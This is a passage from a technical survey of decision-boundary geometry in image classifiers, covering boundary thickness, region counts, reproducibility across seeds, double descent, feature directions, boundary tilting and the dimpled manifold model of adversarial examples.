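Boundary thickness is measured along line segments between pairs of inputs. It is the average length of the part of a segment where g, the difference between the network's probabilities for two classes, lies between two chosen values, usually 0 and 0.75. For a linear classifier with two labels and weights w, this length is about 1.95/|w| if the segment is parallel to w and long enough. Multiplying the weights and the constant term by ten leaves the decision boundary in place but divides its thickness by ten. Thickness therefore depends on the network's probabilities as well as the position of its boundary.

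On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues compared networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), with weight decay, and with mixup, which trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. The boundary was thinnest without weight decay and thickest with mixup, and accuracy on images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, rose in the same order. The order of thickness isn't surprising, since weight decay limits the scale of the logits and mixup directly trains the probabilities to change gradually between images.

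Among ResNet-18 networks trained on adversarial examples with five different ways of reducing overfitting, those with thicker boundaries had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy under attack. The average distance to the boundary in the direction of an attack didn't separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones.

A thicker boundary didn't mean higher accuracy on unaltered images. Yang and colleagues made the boundary thicker by also blending images with pure noise, which they labelled as a separate class. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on damaged images from 78.5% to 83.6%, and accuracy under their strongest direct attack from 2.0% to 11.7%. But accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96.0% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.3% to 72.2% on CIFAR-100.

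In *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, Guan and Loew (2020) use points on the boundary to measure its complexity. They draw lines from a training example in one class to several neighbouring examples in the other and find where each line crosses the boundary. They compute how much the crossings vary along each of several perpendicular directions. The complexity score is the entropy of these amounts of variation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is low if the crossings lie almost on a line and high if they spread evenly in many directions.

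| Data | Network | Test accuracy | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | Three small layers with dropout | 97.0% | 0.087 |
| Breast tumours | One wide layer | 92.1% | 0.113 |
| Cats and dogs | Three convolutional layers | 73.0% | 0.850 |
| Cats and dogs | One convolutional layer | 62.6% | 0.877 |
| Cats and dogs | No convolutional layers | 58.3% | 0.887 |

The more accurate networks have lower complexity scores, and the order for cats and dogs stayed the same with anywhere from 3 to 30 neighbours. But there are only five networks, and both orderings would match the order of accuracy by chance one time in twelve. The very small p-values that Guan and Loew report show that the scores of these networks differ, not that complexity predicts accuracy in general. The networks also differ in design, which could affect both complexity and accuracy.

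In many dimensions, the score doesn't measure bending well either. Crossings on a flat boundary in 30 dimensions can spread along 29 directions. If they spread evenly, the score is log 29 / log 30, or 0.99, although the boundary is as simple as it can be. Guan and Loew do warn of the opposite error, where crossings on a lumpy boundary happen to lie along a simple shape.

The scores for cats and dogs don't fit the printed formula, which divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of input values. With 67,500 input values and 16 crossings, the formula can't give a score above 0.25. The reported scores probably use a smaller divisor, which would change all three by the same factor and keep their order.

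### Tests on larger sets of networks

In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew straight lines between random pairs of training images and counted the stretches of each line that the network gave a single label. This count is one more than the number of boundary crossings. By Crofton's formula, the average number of crossings over all random lines is proportional to a surface's area. Lines between training images aren't spread evenly over the space, so the count measures boundary area weighted towards the places between images.

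They trained networks with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the count and the generalisation gap (the difference between training and test error) was 0.98 within each of three designs and 0.93 across all three. For nine designs, the correlation ranged from 0.84 to 0.98 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.78 to 0.97 on ImageNet.

These are the strongest results for any measure of the boundary's size, but they come from a narrow set of training methods. The ResNet-18 networks had an average gap of about 32 percentage points on CIFAR-10, so many of them generalised badly. When Li and colleagues added randomly cropped and mirrored images to the training, the correlation remained high, but the gap was smaller at the same count. The count can therefore rank networks trained in similar ways but mislead when the training methods differ. It also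 works only late in training, because the correlation was −0.53 after 20 passes through the data.

A high correlation can also arise because one training setting affects both the boundary and the accuracy. The Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning benchmark, a collection of trained image networks in eight groups, is designed to correct for this. It scores a measure by how much information it gives about the generalisation gap among networks that share some settings. A score of zero means that the measure gives no information about the gap.

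On this benchmark, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) found in *Input margins can predict generalization too* that the ordinary distance to the boundary doesn't generally predict generalisation, but that the distance does predict it if the search for the boundary is limited to suitable directions, based on how the data vary. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) also concludes that the ordinary distance is unreliable, and that errors in approximating it can change the networks' ranking.

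Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, tested region counts on the same benchmark. They took 500 slices per network, each through three training images of one class, and counted the regions in each slice. They also measured the share of the slice with any label other than that class. The table compares these two measures with the distance in limited directions:

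| Measure | Average score on the four test groups | Range over all eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of regions | 17.0 | 2.5 to 37.1 |
| Share of the slice with other labels | 25.9 | 0.1 to 40.1 |
| Distance in limited directions | 27.3 | 4.9 to 52.0 |

The number of regions predicts generalisation to some extent, but much less consistently than the correlations of 0.98 suggest. The share of the slice with other labels was a better predictor on average, although it measures the space those labels take up rather than the amount of boundary around them.

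A theoretical argument supports distance as a predictor despite these mixed results. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, consider a finite set of two-label classifiers whose average distance to the boundary is at least S. Apart from constants and sampling error, the gap between test and training error is at most the largest of

1/√N, (1/S)√(cp/(Nd)) and 2exp(−dS²/(8c)).

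Here N is the number of training examples, d is the number of input dimensions, c describes how widely the data spread, and p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which plays the role of the number of parameters. In the middle term, a greater distance S compensates for a larger p, so a large network can still generalise. The proof assumes that smooth functions of the data are rarely far from their average, and von Berg and colleagues leave open how well real images meet this condition.

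In their experiments, the average distance and the test accuracy both increased as they made networks wider. But they varied only the size of the networks, and the fully connected ones reached only about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Changing the training method can increase the distance and reduce accuracy. In the ResNet-50 of Paiton and colleagues, adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images but lowered accuracy on unaltered ones. The bound allows this because it limits only how far test accuracy can fall below training accuracy, and both can be low. Von Berg and colleagues also expect accuracy to fall when the boundary is pushed beyond its ideal distance.

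How much the boundary varies may matter, as well as its size or distance. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, found that networks with less variable boundaries generalised better, and proved a bound on the error that doesn't explicitly depend on network size.

Any such measure should also stay about the same when a small change in training barely affects accuracy. Zhang and Louis (2025) show in *Position* that many measures based on a network's weights do not. For a ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST, switching from SGD to Adam reduced one widely used measure from about 100,000 to about 0.1, and lowering Adam's learning rate brought it back above 100,000, while the test error hardly changed. One cause of this problem is that weights can be rescaled without changing the predicted labels. Such rescaling can't affect a measure that depends only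 on those labels, but it can affect boundary thickness, which changes with the scale of the logits.

A measure that depends only on the labels a network assigns can still fail to predict accuracy on new data. In the fully connected MNIST networks of Burfitt and colleagues, the best dropout rate was about 0.1 with both SGD and Adam, but as dropout increased, LAdvBvol fell under SGD and rose under Adam.

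## How the boundary changes during training and between training runs

A random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images, so two runs with different seeds produce different networks. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared the decision boundaries of such networks in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* They found strong similarities between runs of one architecture and visible differences between architectures.

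### Comparing two networks on a slice

Each comparison uses a slice through three random training images from CIFAR-10. The first axis runs from one image to another. The second is the part of the direction to the third image that is perpendicular to the first. The slice extends about 10% beyond the images.

To compare two networks, Somepalli and colleagues label 2,500 points on each of 500 slices with both. Their reproducibility score is the share of points that get the same label from both networks. They liken it to "intersection over union", a stricter measure on which a score of 84% would be 72%. For comparison, two networks that each divided a slice evenly between three labels, independently of each other, would agree on a third of the points.

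The choice of real images matters, because on slices through images of random pixels the networks gave nearly everything the same label, which was "bird" for a DenseNet and "frog" or "automobile" for a vision transformer. Somepalli and colleagues offer a proof that a network's output must be almost constant over such images if it changes slowly enough with the input. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks change too fast for the proof to guarantee anything. If a network is almost certain of an image's label and the boundary is 0.11 away, the probability of that label has to fall by about half over that distance. The uniform slices were still observed, and they mean that the score describes little besides the space between photographs.

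### Architecture, optimiser and chance

The final supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* reports how much training runs agree when they differ only in their random seed. Its altered images are test images after changes such as cropping, rotation and blur.

| Network | Test images | Altered test images | Slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, 30 times normal width | 96.24% | 84.79% | 86.61% |
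| ResNet-18 | 95.96% | 84.02% | 83.74% |
| Vision transformer | 86.94% | 78.44% | 75.13% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.55% | 69.89% | 66.51% |

Two ResNet-18 networks disagree on 4% of test images but on 16% of the points on a slice, which are blends of photographs. The 16% disagreement is due to chance, and comparing test predictions would miss most of it. The networks also disagree more on altered images than on test images, so the extra disagreement isn't limited to blends.

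Other features of the slices recur with every seed. On one slice through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, both of which cut the image into patches, consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. Fully connected networks had the most fragmented regions. Convolutional networks resembled one another whether or not they had connections that skip layers, and wider ones were more reproducible from seed to seed.

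These differences come from the architecture or from something that varies with it, and accuracy is the obvious candidate. The ResNet-18 networks were 95.30% accurate and the vision transformers only 75.49%, so ResNet-18 was right and the transformer wrong on at least 19.8% of the test images. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that the two make similar predictions on test data but draw very different boundaries. The accuracies contradict the claim about similar predictions. A transformer trained to match ResNet-18's accuracy would be a fairer test of the claim about boundaries.

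The transformers' mistakes weren't mostly random, though. Two runs that are each right about 75% of the time can agree on 87% of images only if they give the same wrong label to at least 11% of all images.

Somepalli and colleagues also compared optimisers, the rules for updating the weights. SAM modifies SGD to favour weights whose close neighbours also give a low loss.

| Network | Agreement on slices: Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM | Test accuracy: Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM |
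|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.81% | 83.74% | 87.22% | 93.04% | 95.30% | 95.68% |
| VGG-19 | 81.19% | 80.92% | 84.21% | 92.87% | 93.13% | 93.90% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.80% | 66.51% | 68.06% | 82.22% | 82.04% | 82.18% |
| Vision transformer | 69.55% | 75.13% | 75.19% | 70.89% | 75.49% | 74.72% |

SAM gave the highest agreement for all four networks, though only by a tiny margin for the transformer. SGD gave higher agreement than Adam for only two of the four, although the paper describes SGD as more reproducible.

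The images and targets a network trains on also affect its boundary. In distillation, a student network learns from the outputs of a trained teacher. Nearly every student's boundary was closer to its teacher's than was the boundary of an ordinarily trained network with the same design and starting weights. The effect of mixup, which trains on blended images, differed between architectures. ResNet-18 networks trained with and without mixup agreed on 77.4% of points, less than two ordinary runs do, while vision transformers trained with and without it agreed on 80.8%, more than two ordinary runs do.

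### Runs that start almost identically

Starting two runs from nearly the same weights doesn't remove the disagreement. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, trained pairs of networks whose starting weights differed by amounts spanning ten orders of magnitude. Their main example was VGG-12, trained on MNIST with half the labels wrong. After training, the two networks in a pair disagreed on about 2.9% of inputs, and shrinking the initial difference didn't reduce this. The calculations were exactly repeatable, so rounding errors that vary from run to run can't be the cause.

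Their explanation is that the starting weights leading to one outcome are interspersed, at every scale, with starting weights leading to others. They support this by analyzing a network with only four weights. For large networks, the evidence is that the measurements fit the same pattern. The pattern also appeared in ResNets, in the language model BERT, and in training without wrong labels. Lower learning rates made the outcome reproducible but usually made training less successful.

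Where small initial differences mattered, error on new data was larger when the two networks disagreed more. Lei and colleagues similarly found that networks with less variable boundaries generalise better.

The effect of the seed also depends on what is measured. Paiton and colleagues found that it had little effect on boundary distances for MNIST. However, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a verifier can prove that the label stays the same within a set distance. The paper compares this with a standard deviation of 0.1% in the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

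Both results can be right. If the proven distances for many inputs are close to the threshold, a small shift in the boundary moves many of those distances across the threshold. A verifier's bounds can also be looser for one network than for another, even if both networks' boundaries are equally far from the inputs.

### Double descent

Disagreement between runs is greatest near the size at which a network can just fit its training data. As a network grows, its test error may fall, rise to a peak near this same size, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent.

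Somepalli and colleagues reproduced double descent with ResNet-18 networks of different widths, set by a number k that is 64 in the standard version. They trained each network for 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, once with the correct labels and once with 20% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones. With some labels wrong, test error fell to a low at k = 4 as width increased, rose to a peak at k = 10 and then fell steadily. With the correct labels, there was no pronounced peak.

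The peak occurs at a smaller width than a perfect fit does. At k = 10, the networks trained with wrong labels fitted most of the correctly labelled images but missed some of the mislabelled ones. They reached zero training error only at a much greater width.

Later work confirms that double descent depends heavily on wrong labels. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) compared 0%, 20% and 60% wrong labels. Double descent grew with the share of wrong labels and was absent from the test error at 0%. Test error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) found that this pattern disappeared when the labels were correct. With wrong labels, a linear classifier trained on the network's features was more accurate than the network itself, so the last layer was responsible for part of the poor boundary.

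To see what happens to the boundary at the peak, Somepalli and colleagues counted the connected single-label patches on each of 1,000 slices and called the average the fragmentation score. With wrong labels, the score rose to a sharp peak near k = 10 and fell again in wider networks. The score also peaked with correct labels, at about k = 7, although test error did not.

Agreement between runs showed the opposite pattern, high for narrow and wide networks and lower near k = 10. It dipped slightly there even when the labels were correct. The drop was similar when the runs started from the same weights but sampled the data differently.

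### What happens around mislabelled images

Most of the fragmentation at the peak is not needed to fit the wrong labels. Some patches might be unavoidable, because a network that fits a wrong label needs a patch of that label around the image. But Somepalli and colleagues used the same wrong labels in every run, so these patches should appear in roughly the same places each time. The low agreement at k = 10 shows that many patches do not. The standard network, with k = 64, also fits almost all the wrong labels with far fewer patches.

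In slices of input space through three automobile images, one of them mislabelled, the boundaries are chaotic at k = 10, and the mislabelled image lies only just inside a region with its assigned label. At k = 64 the boundaries are smooth, and the image is in the middle of such a region.

Somepalli and colleagues checked this by measuring how far images lie from the boundary in random directions. Mislabelled images were closer to the boundary than correctly labelled ones, but from width k = 10 upwards the distance grew for both. Test error fell over the same widths, so they conclude that it falls because the unnecessary patches disappear, not because the regions around mislabelled images shrink.

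The weakness is the use of random directions, because other photographs don't lie in random directions from an image. A region could widen in most random directions and still narrow towards photographs of other automobiles.

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, partly fill this gap. They applied increasingly strong realistic changes to each training image, such as shifts in position or colour, and measured how sharply the loss varied along the way. It varied most sharply in networks near the size needed to just fit the data, especially around mislabelled images. In large networks, the loss varied smoothly around those images, and the wrong label extended over large volumes. The networks that best tolerate wrong labels therefore don't confine them to tiny spikes, contrary to the analogy with fitting a curve through noisy points. They also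 found settings in which a smoother network was no more accurate, so smoothness alone doesn't explain the second fall in error.

### From a slice to the whole space

A region that looks broken on a slice may be connected outside it, just as a doughnut cut in half shows two separate discs. A slice can just as easily miss separate pieces altogether. The fragmentation score can therefore be higher or lower than the true number of pieces.

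In trained CIFAR-100 networks, Swaminathan and Akgün filled every loop they tested with a surface that stayed within one label, even though the first surface they tried often crossed other labels. Patches of other labels on a flat slice can be just as easy to avoid.

The fragmentation score measures how often the boundary cuts through the space between images, so the peak at k = 10 is good evidence that the boundary there is crumpled. The classes could also have split into separate regions, since some networks trained on wrong labels have disconnected regions, but showing this would take a search for paths in the networks at the peak.

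### Distance to the boundary during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, observed that the boundary moved closer to the images for most of training. They used DeepFool to estimate the distance to the boundary for 1,000 training and 1,000 test images after every pass through the data. The main results cover the first 40 passes of a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST.

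Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. Their average distance from it jumped after the first pass and then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. It was about the same for training and test images. The distance also fell slightly for a fully connected network on MNIST, even though the network's error was already close to zero. The abstract also mentions CIFAR-10, but the paper leaves those results to a future version.

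Mickisch and colleagues then replaced half the images in each training batch with adversarial examples. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance stayed higher, declined less and began to decline later. On MNIST, it rose slightly during training and was nearly twice as large as with ordinary training.

The networks' size probably doesn't explain the decline, because networks of the same design kept the boundary away under adversarial training. Overfitting is also an unlikely explanation, because test error was falling at the same time. Mickisch and colleagues have no firm explanation.

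Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distance fell under both kinds of training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that training corrects errors by moving the boundary towards the misclassified images. Each newly corrected image is at first just on the correct side, which lowers the average distance for correctly classified images. They note that this accounts for only part of the decline.

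All these distances are upper bounds found by one search method, DeepFool. If DeepFool overestimated the distance more in the early networks than in the later ones, some of the measured decline would come from the search. Mickisch and colleagues call for checks with other attacks and verification.

Newer work suggests that during training the boundary moves closer to an image in a few directions and farther away in most others. *Neural Expansion* (2026) ranks the directions around an image by how strongly they change the network's features, and measures how far the image can move along each before its label changes. In a fully connected MNIST network, the average distance rose by roughly 60% between the first and fiftieth passes through the training data. The distance grew along the directions that barely affect the features and shrank along those that affect them most. An adversarial attack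 looks for the shortest path across the boundary, which tends to lie along the sensitive directions, so the distance it finds can fall while the average rises.

*Neural Expansion* also argues that this growth is a cause of generalisation, but its evidence is less convincing. Distance and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 during training, but almost any two quantities that both rise steadily would correlate this strongly. In a separate experiment, a penalty that restricted the growth lowered accuracy on MNIST from 87.38% to 75.18%, while one that encouraged it raised accuracy to 89.04%. But the restricting penalty works by teaching the network to misclassify altered training images, which could reduce accuracy regardless of any change in the distances. The paper examines vision transformers only after training, so whether their boundaries move in the same way remains open.

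The ease of filling loops showed no such trend during training. Swaminathan and Akgün tested CIFAR-100 networks from two seeds after 1, 3, 10 and 30 passes, using 90 to 100 loops each time. Accuracy rose from about 25% to 68%. For one seed, the median number of patches in a filling fell from about 26,000 after 1 pass to about 6,500 after 3, and had risen to about 16,000 by 30 passes. For the other, it fell from about 23,500 after 1 pass to about 9,700 after 10, then rose to about 18,000 after 30.

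## What boundary distances say about the features a network uses

The distance from an image to the decision boundary varies greatly with direction. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) argue that the boundary comes close only in directions that help separate the training classes. If so, the directions in which the boundary is close show which features the network uses. A feature here is any pattern in the data that carries information about the label.

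### Distance inside a chosen subspace

Their method restricts DeepFool to a subspace S and records the length of the shortest change within S that alters the label. If the boundary is flat with normal w, this distance is

|F(x)| / |P_S w|,

where P_S w is the part of the normal that lies in S. The distance is shortest if S contains the whole normal, and infinite if the normal is perpendicular to S.

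To try this on data with a known feature, they generated 10,000 training points with 100 coordinates each. One coordinate separated the two classes by a fixed gap, and the other 99 were random noise with a standard deviation of 1. They then rotated the data at random, so that the useful direction didn't match any single input. A network with ten hidden layers learned to classify every test point correctly. The table gives median distances for this network and for logistic regression, which is a linear classifier:

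| Directions searched | Deep network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The useful direction | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| Three random noise directions | 102 | 193 |
| Three random directions out of all 100 | 27.9 | 12.1 |

The paper's formula puts the classes 10 apart, but nearly all of the linear classifier's distances in the useful direction lie between 2.39 and 2.60, which fits a gap of 5.

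The deep network's boundary is about five times as far away in the noise directions as in the useful one. The distance in the noise directions, 12.4, is more than 12 standard deviations of the noise in any single direction, so ordinary data almost never reach the boundary that way. Even the linear classifier's boundary is at a finite distance in the noise directions, because in a finite sample the noise differs slightly between the classes by chance, and training picks up some of that difference.

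The last row shows why the choice of directions matters. A random subspace nearly always overlaps a little with the useful direction, so searching there does not distinguish the useful direction from the noise.

For images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies represent broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies represent fine detail. Each subspace contained a band of neighbouring frequencies. In networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close to the images in the low-frequency bands and far from them in the high-frequency bands. In a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, the distances were much more even. When the researchers replaced the frequency bands with random subspaces, the differences in distance disappeared.

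### Moving information between frequencies

To test whether this pattern comes from the architecture or the data, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The swapped images look like static to a person, but LeNet was 99.34% accurate on the swapped MNIST digits, compared with 99.35% on the originals. On MNIST and ImageNet, the distances to the boundary also swapped, though not exactly. The data therefore largely determine in which directions the boundary is near.

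They next trained a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 images that kept only the lowest quarter of their frequencies. The boundary moved far away from the images in the high-frequency bands. This network was 89.67% accurate on unfiltered test images, against 93.03% for a network trained on unfiltered images. The network trained on unfiltered images classified only 27.45% of the low-frequency images correctly, so it had been relying on fine detail. Training it for a few more passes on low-frequency images was enough to push its boundary away in the high-frequency bands.

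The boundary also recedes when a network forgets features. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on low-frequency and high-frequency versions of CIFAR-10 together, and it reached 57.29% accuracy on the high-frequency version. After 30 more epochs on the low-frequency version alone, that accuracy fell to 10.01%, which is chance, and the boundary moved farther from the images in high-frequency directions. Another 30 epochs on both versions restored the accuracy and brought the boundary most of the way back.

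Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images in every frequency band, and most in the high frequencies. This is odd because the changes made to the CIFAR-10 images during training were almost entirely low-frequency. On ImageNet, even before adversarial training, the distance to the boundary in the high bands was much larger than the size of the changes made during training.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain this with a second artificial data set, in which either of two perpendicular directions is enough to classify every point. Along the first direction, the classes lie at −ε and ε. Along the second, they alternate every 10 units, forming stripes. The network relied almost entirely on the stripes when ε was below 0.2, and on the first direction when ε was above 0.5. Moving the training points by a few tenths of a unit along the first direction therefore removed boundaries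 in the second. On this account, the small changes that adversarial training makes to images keep the network from using some features, which changes the boundary in other directions.

A related experiment fits this account less well. A trained ResNet-18 was trained a little longer after 100 of its CIFAR-10 training images were replaced with adversarial versions under the correct labels. The boundary moved much farther away from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack, but changed far less around 1,000 unaltered images. Test accuracy stayed at 90%. If the network had stopped using a feature altogether, the boundary should have moved away from the other images too.

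### From a short distance to a used feature

Crossing the decision boundary a short distance from an image shows that the network's label depends on the searched directions near that image. To conclude that those directions helped separate the training classes, one has to assume that training creates such dependence only where it reduces errors. The swapping and filtering experiments support this assumption, but it can fail for several reasons.

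Boundary distances may show which of several available features an architecture learns easily. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) reports that many convolutional networks have difficulty separating two classes that a flat boundary could separate, if the feature that distinguishes them lies in an unfavourable direction. Each architecture has its own ranking of directions. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) describes a more recent hypothesis, by Movahedi and colleagues, that these biases persist through training. Swapping the frequencies in ImageNet reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.15% to 68.12%. This may reflect such a bias, although the network trained on the swapped images also made fewer passes through the data than planned.

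A long distance is also weaker evidence than a short one, because DeepFool can miss a nearby crossing and a feature that the network ignores may still be useful. A ResNet-18 trained on MNIST digits without their lowest frequencies was 98.71% accurate on these filtered digits, but one trained on ordinary digits was only 15.73% accurate on them. The high frequencies therefore contain enough information to identify the digits, but the ordinary network hardly uses it.

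Boundary distance also depends on the scale of the data. If two classes differ by 5 units in a direction that the network uses, the boundary is about 2.5 units away, but if they differ by 200 units, it is about 100 away, as far as in the three random noise directions above. Photographs vary much more in low frequencies than in high ones, so equal distances in two bands don't imply that the network uses them equally. Swapping the frequencies swaps both their scales and their information, and filtering removes both, so neither separates the effect of scale from that of information. Enlarging the pattern in one band without changing its information would.

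Tanay and Griffin (2016) describe an extreme case in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s after rescaling the images so that they varied equally in every direction. It misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to move a digit across the boundary. This change was in a direction that had nothing to do with 3s or 7s. Numerical error had left traces of variation in directions where the images don't vary, and the rescaling magnified them.

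### The tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin use such cases to explain why boundaries pass so close to data. They start from a flat boundary halfway between the average images of two classes, perpendicular to the line that joins them. Tilting this boundary towards a direction in which the images hardly vary changes almost none of their labels, but brings the boundary much closer to them.

For normally distributed data, they calculate the share of points that change label when the tilt goes from θ₁ to θ₂:

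(1/π)[arctan(s tan θ₂) − arctan(s tan θ₁)].

Here s is the standard deviation in the direction of the tilt divided by that in the original direction. If s is 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels but shrinks the distance from the class averages to the boundary by a factor of 6.3.

Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilts to overfitting. A direction with little variation can separate a few awkward training images that the main directions can't. In their key experiment, they trained linear classifiers on 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting. The boundary was tilted by about 4° from the halfway position with the strongest penalty and by about 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest in between. As the penalty weakened further, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the adversarial changes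 turned from visible strokes into faint noise like the noise that fools deep networks. The boundary never tilted into directions with no variation, since these can't help to fit any image. From these results, Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks overfit in the same way, but with curved boundaries.

The main objection to the tilting account is that a tilt due to overfitting reflects accidents of the training sample, so its direction shouldn't help to classify new images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that adversarial changes do help, which threatens the claim that overfitting causes the tilt. Tanay and Griffin's account partly answers this, because they distinguish tilts that only fit the training sample from tilts that reduce test error, and their geometry allows the useful ones to be strong. *Bridging Adversarial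 Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) keeps the geometry and conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt towards directions of low variation.

### Useful features that people can't see

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that assigns a number f(x) to each image x. With two labels, y = −1 and y = 1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker changes each image, within a set limit, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so networks learn the non-robust ones too, and adversarial attacks exploit them.

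In the key experiment, each CIFAR-10 training image was given a random target label and altered, by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, until a trained network assigned it that label. A new network was then trained on the altered images with their target labels. To a person, these look like clear photographs with wrong labels. The new network was still 63.3% accurate on ordinary test images with their true labels, compared with 10% by chance. The same experiment on images from nine broad groups of ImageNet classes gave an accuracy of 87.9%.

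Gabriel Goh pointed out that some visible traces of the target class might have leaked into the altered images. Ilyas and colleagues address this concern with a harder version, in which every image of one class gets the label of the next. The visible content consistently points to the wrong label, so learning from it would reduce test accuracy. Accuracy was lower than in the first version but still well above chance, at 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet groups.

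This explanation predicts that the boundary lies close to an image in directions where a small change carries real information about the label. The shared curved directions that Jetley and colleagues found to be important for classification fit this description. Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two normally distributed classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate boundary then has the normal Σ⁻¹μ, which leans towards directions in which the data vary little, as the normal of a tilted boundary does.

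For example, let the class averages be (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with standard deviations of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.05 in the second. The boundary whose points are equally far from both averages is 1.005 from each and classifies 84% of points correctly. The most accurate boundary depends almost entirely on the second coordinate. It is only 0.125 from each average but classifies 98.7% of points correctly. If the difference in the second coordinate had existed only in the training sample, this same boundary would classify just 67% of new points correctly. The two explanations can therefore predict the same boundary near the training data and differ only in how well they predict it will work on new points.

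Preetum Nakkiran raised a different objection by constructing adversarial examples that fool one network but not others, and from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary images. These examples evidently don't depend on useful features. Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed to explain every adversarial example, and that non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable even if there are other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a truly useful feature should also help when a network learns in other ways, such as without labels, whereas Ilyas and colleagues tested only ordinary classification. This objection matters less for explaining a classifier's boundary, because the boundary depends on whatever features help that classifier.

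### The dimpled manifold

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved sheet with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If the sheet is drawn as horizontal, with images of cats and bowls of guacamole scattered across it, they propose that the boundary lies almost flat against it, dipping just below the cats and rising just above the guacamole, rather than standing as a vertical wall between the two groups. In this model, an adversarial change moves an image a short way straight up or down off the sheet, which is why the change looks like noise and not like guacamole.

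According to Shamir and colleagues, the boundary first moves quickly to lie close to the manifold, then slowly forms shallow dimples that put each training image on its correct side. A network with one hidden layer went through these two phases when trained on points along a line in the plane and on points in a flat sheet in three dimensions. The evidence from real images is weaker. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated, but Shamir and colleagues note that it was already small before training. Mickisch and colleagues saw the distance rise at first on Fashion-MNIST.

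Their key experiment on real images compares attacks along the manifold with attacks perpendicular to it. They estimated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short code and reconstruct the image from it. On CIFAR-10, attacks perpendicular to the manifold needed changes only 1% larger than unrestricted attacks did, while attacks along it needed changes 6.23 times as large as unrestricted attacks did.

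The obvious objection is that nearly all directions are perpendicular to a manifold with so few dimensions. Their CIFAR-10 manifold has 128 dimensions out of 3,072, so even random noise is almost perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues include a comparison with random directions, in which they divide the length of a change by the length of its part along the manifold:

| Data | Random direction | Adversarial change | Extra length needed along the manifold |
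|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 times |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 times |

CIFAR-10 is the only data set on which adversarial changes are more perpendicular to the manifold than random changes. Shamir and colleagues reply that MNIST is a special case, because a linear classifier can handle it, and that the angle is large on all three data sets. But the last column adds little support for dimples, because a flat boundary without them would produce much the same distances. If the boundary were flat and the adversarial change ran along its normal, the last two columns would be equal, and they nearly are.

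The autoencoder's estimate of the manifold is also coarse. CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 from their reconstructions but only about 0.3 from the decision boundary. The autoencoder may still give roughly the right directions, but it can't show where the boundary lies relative to the manifold at such small distances.

### Where the predictions differ
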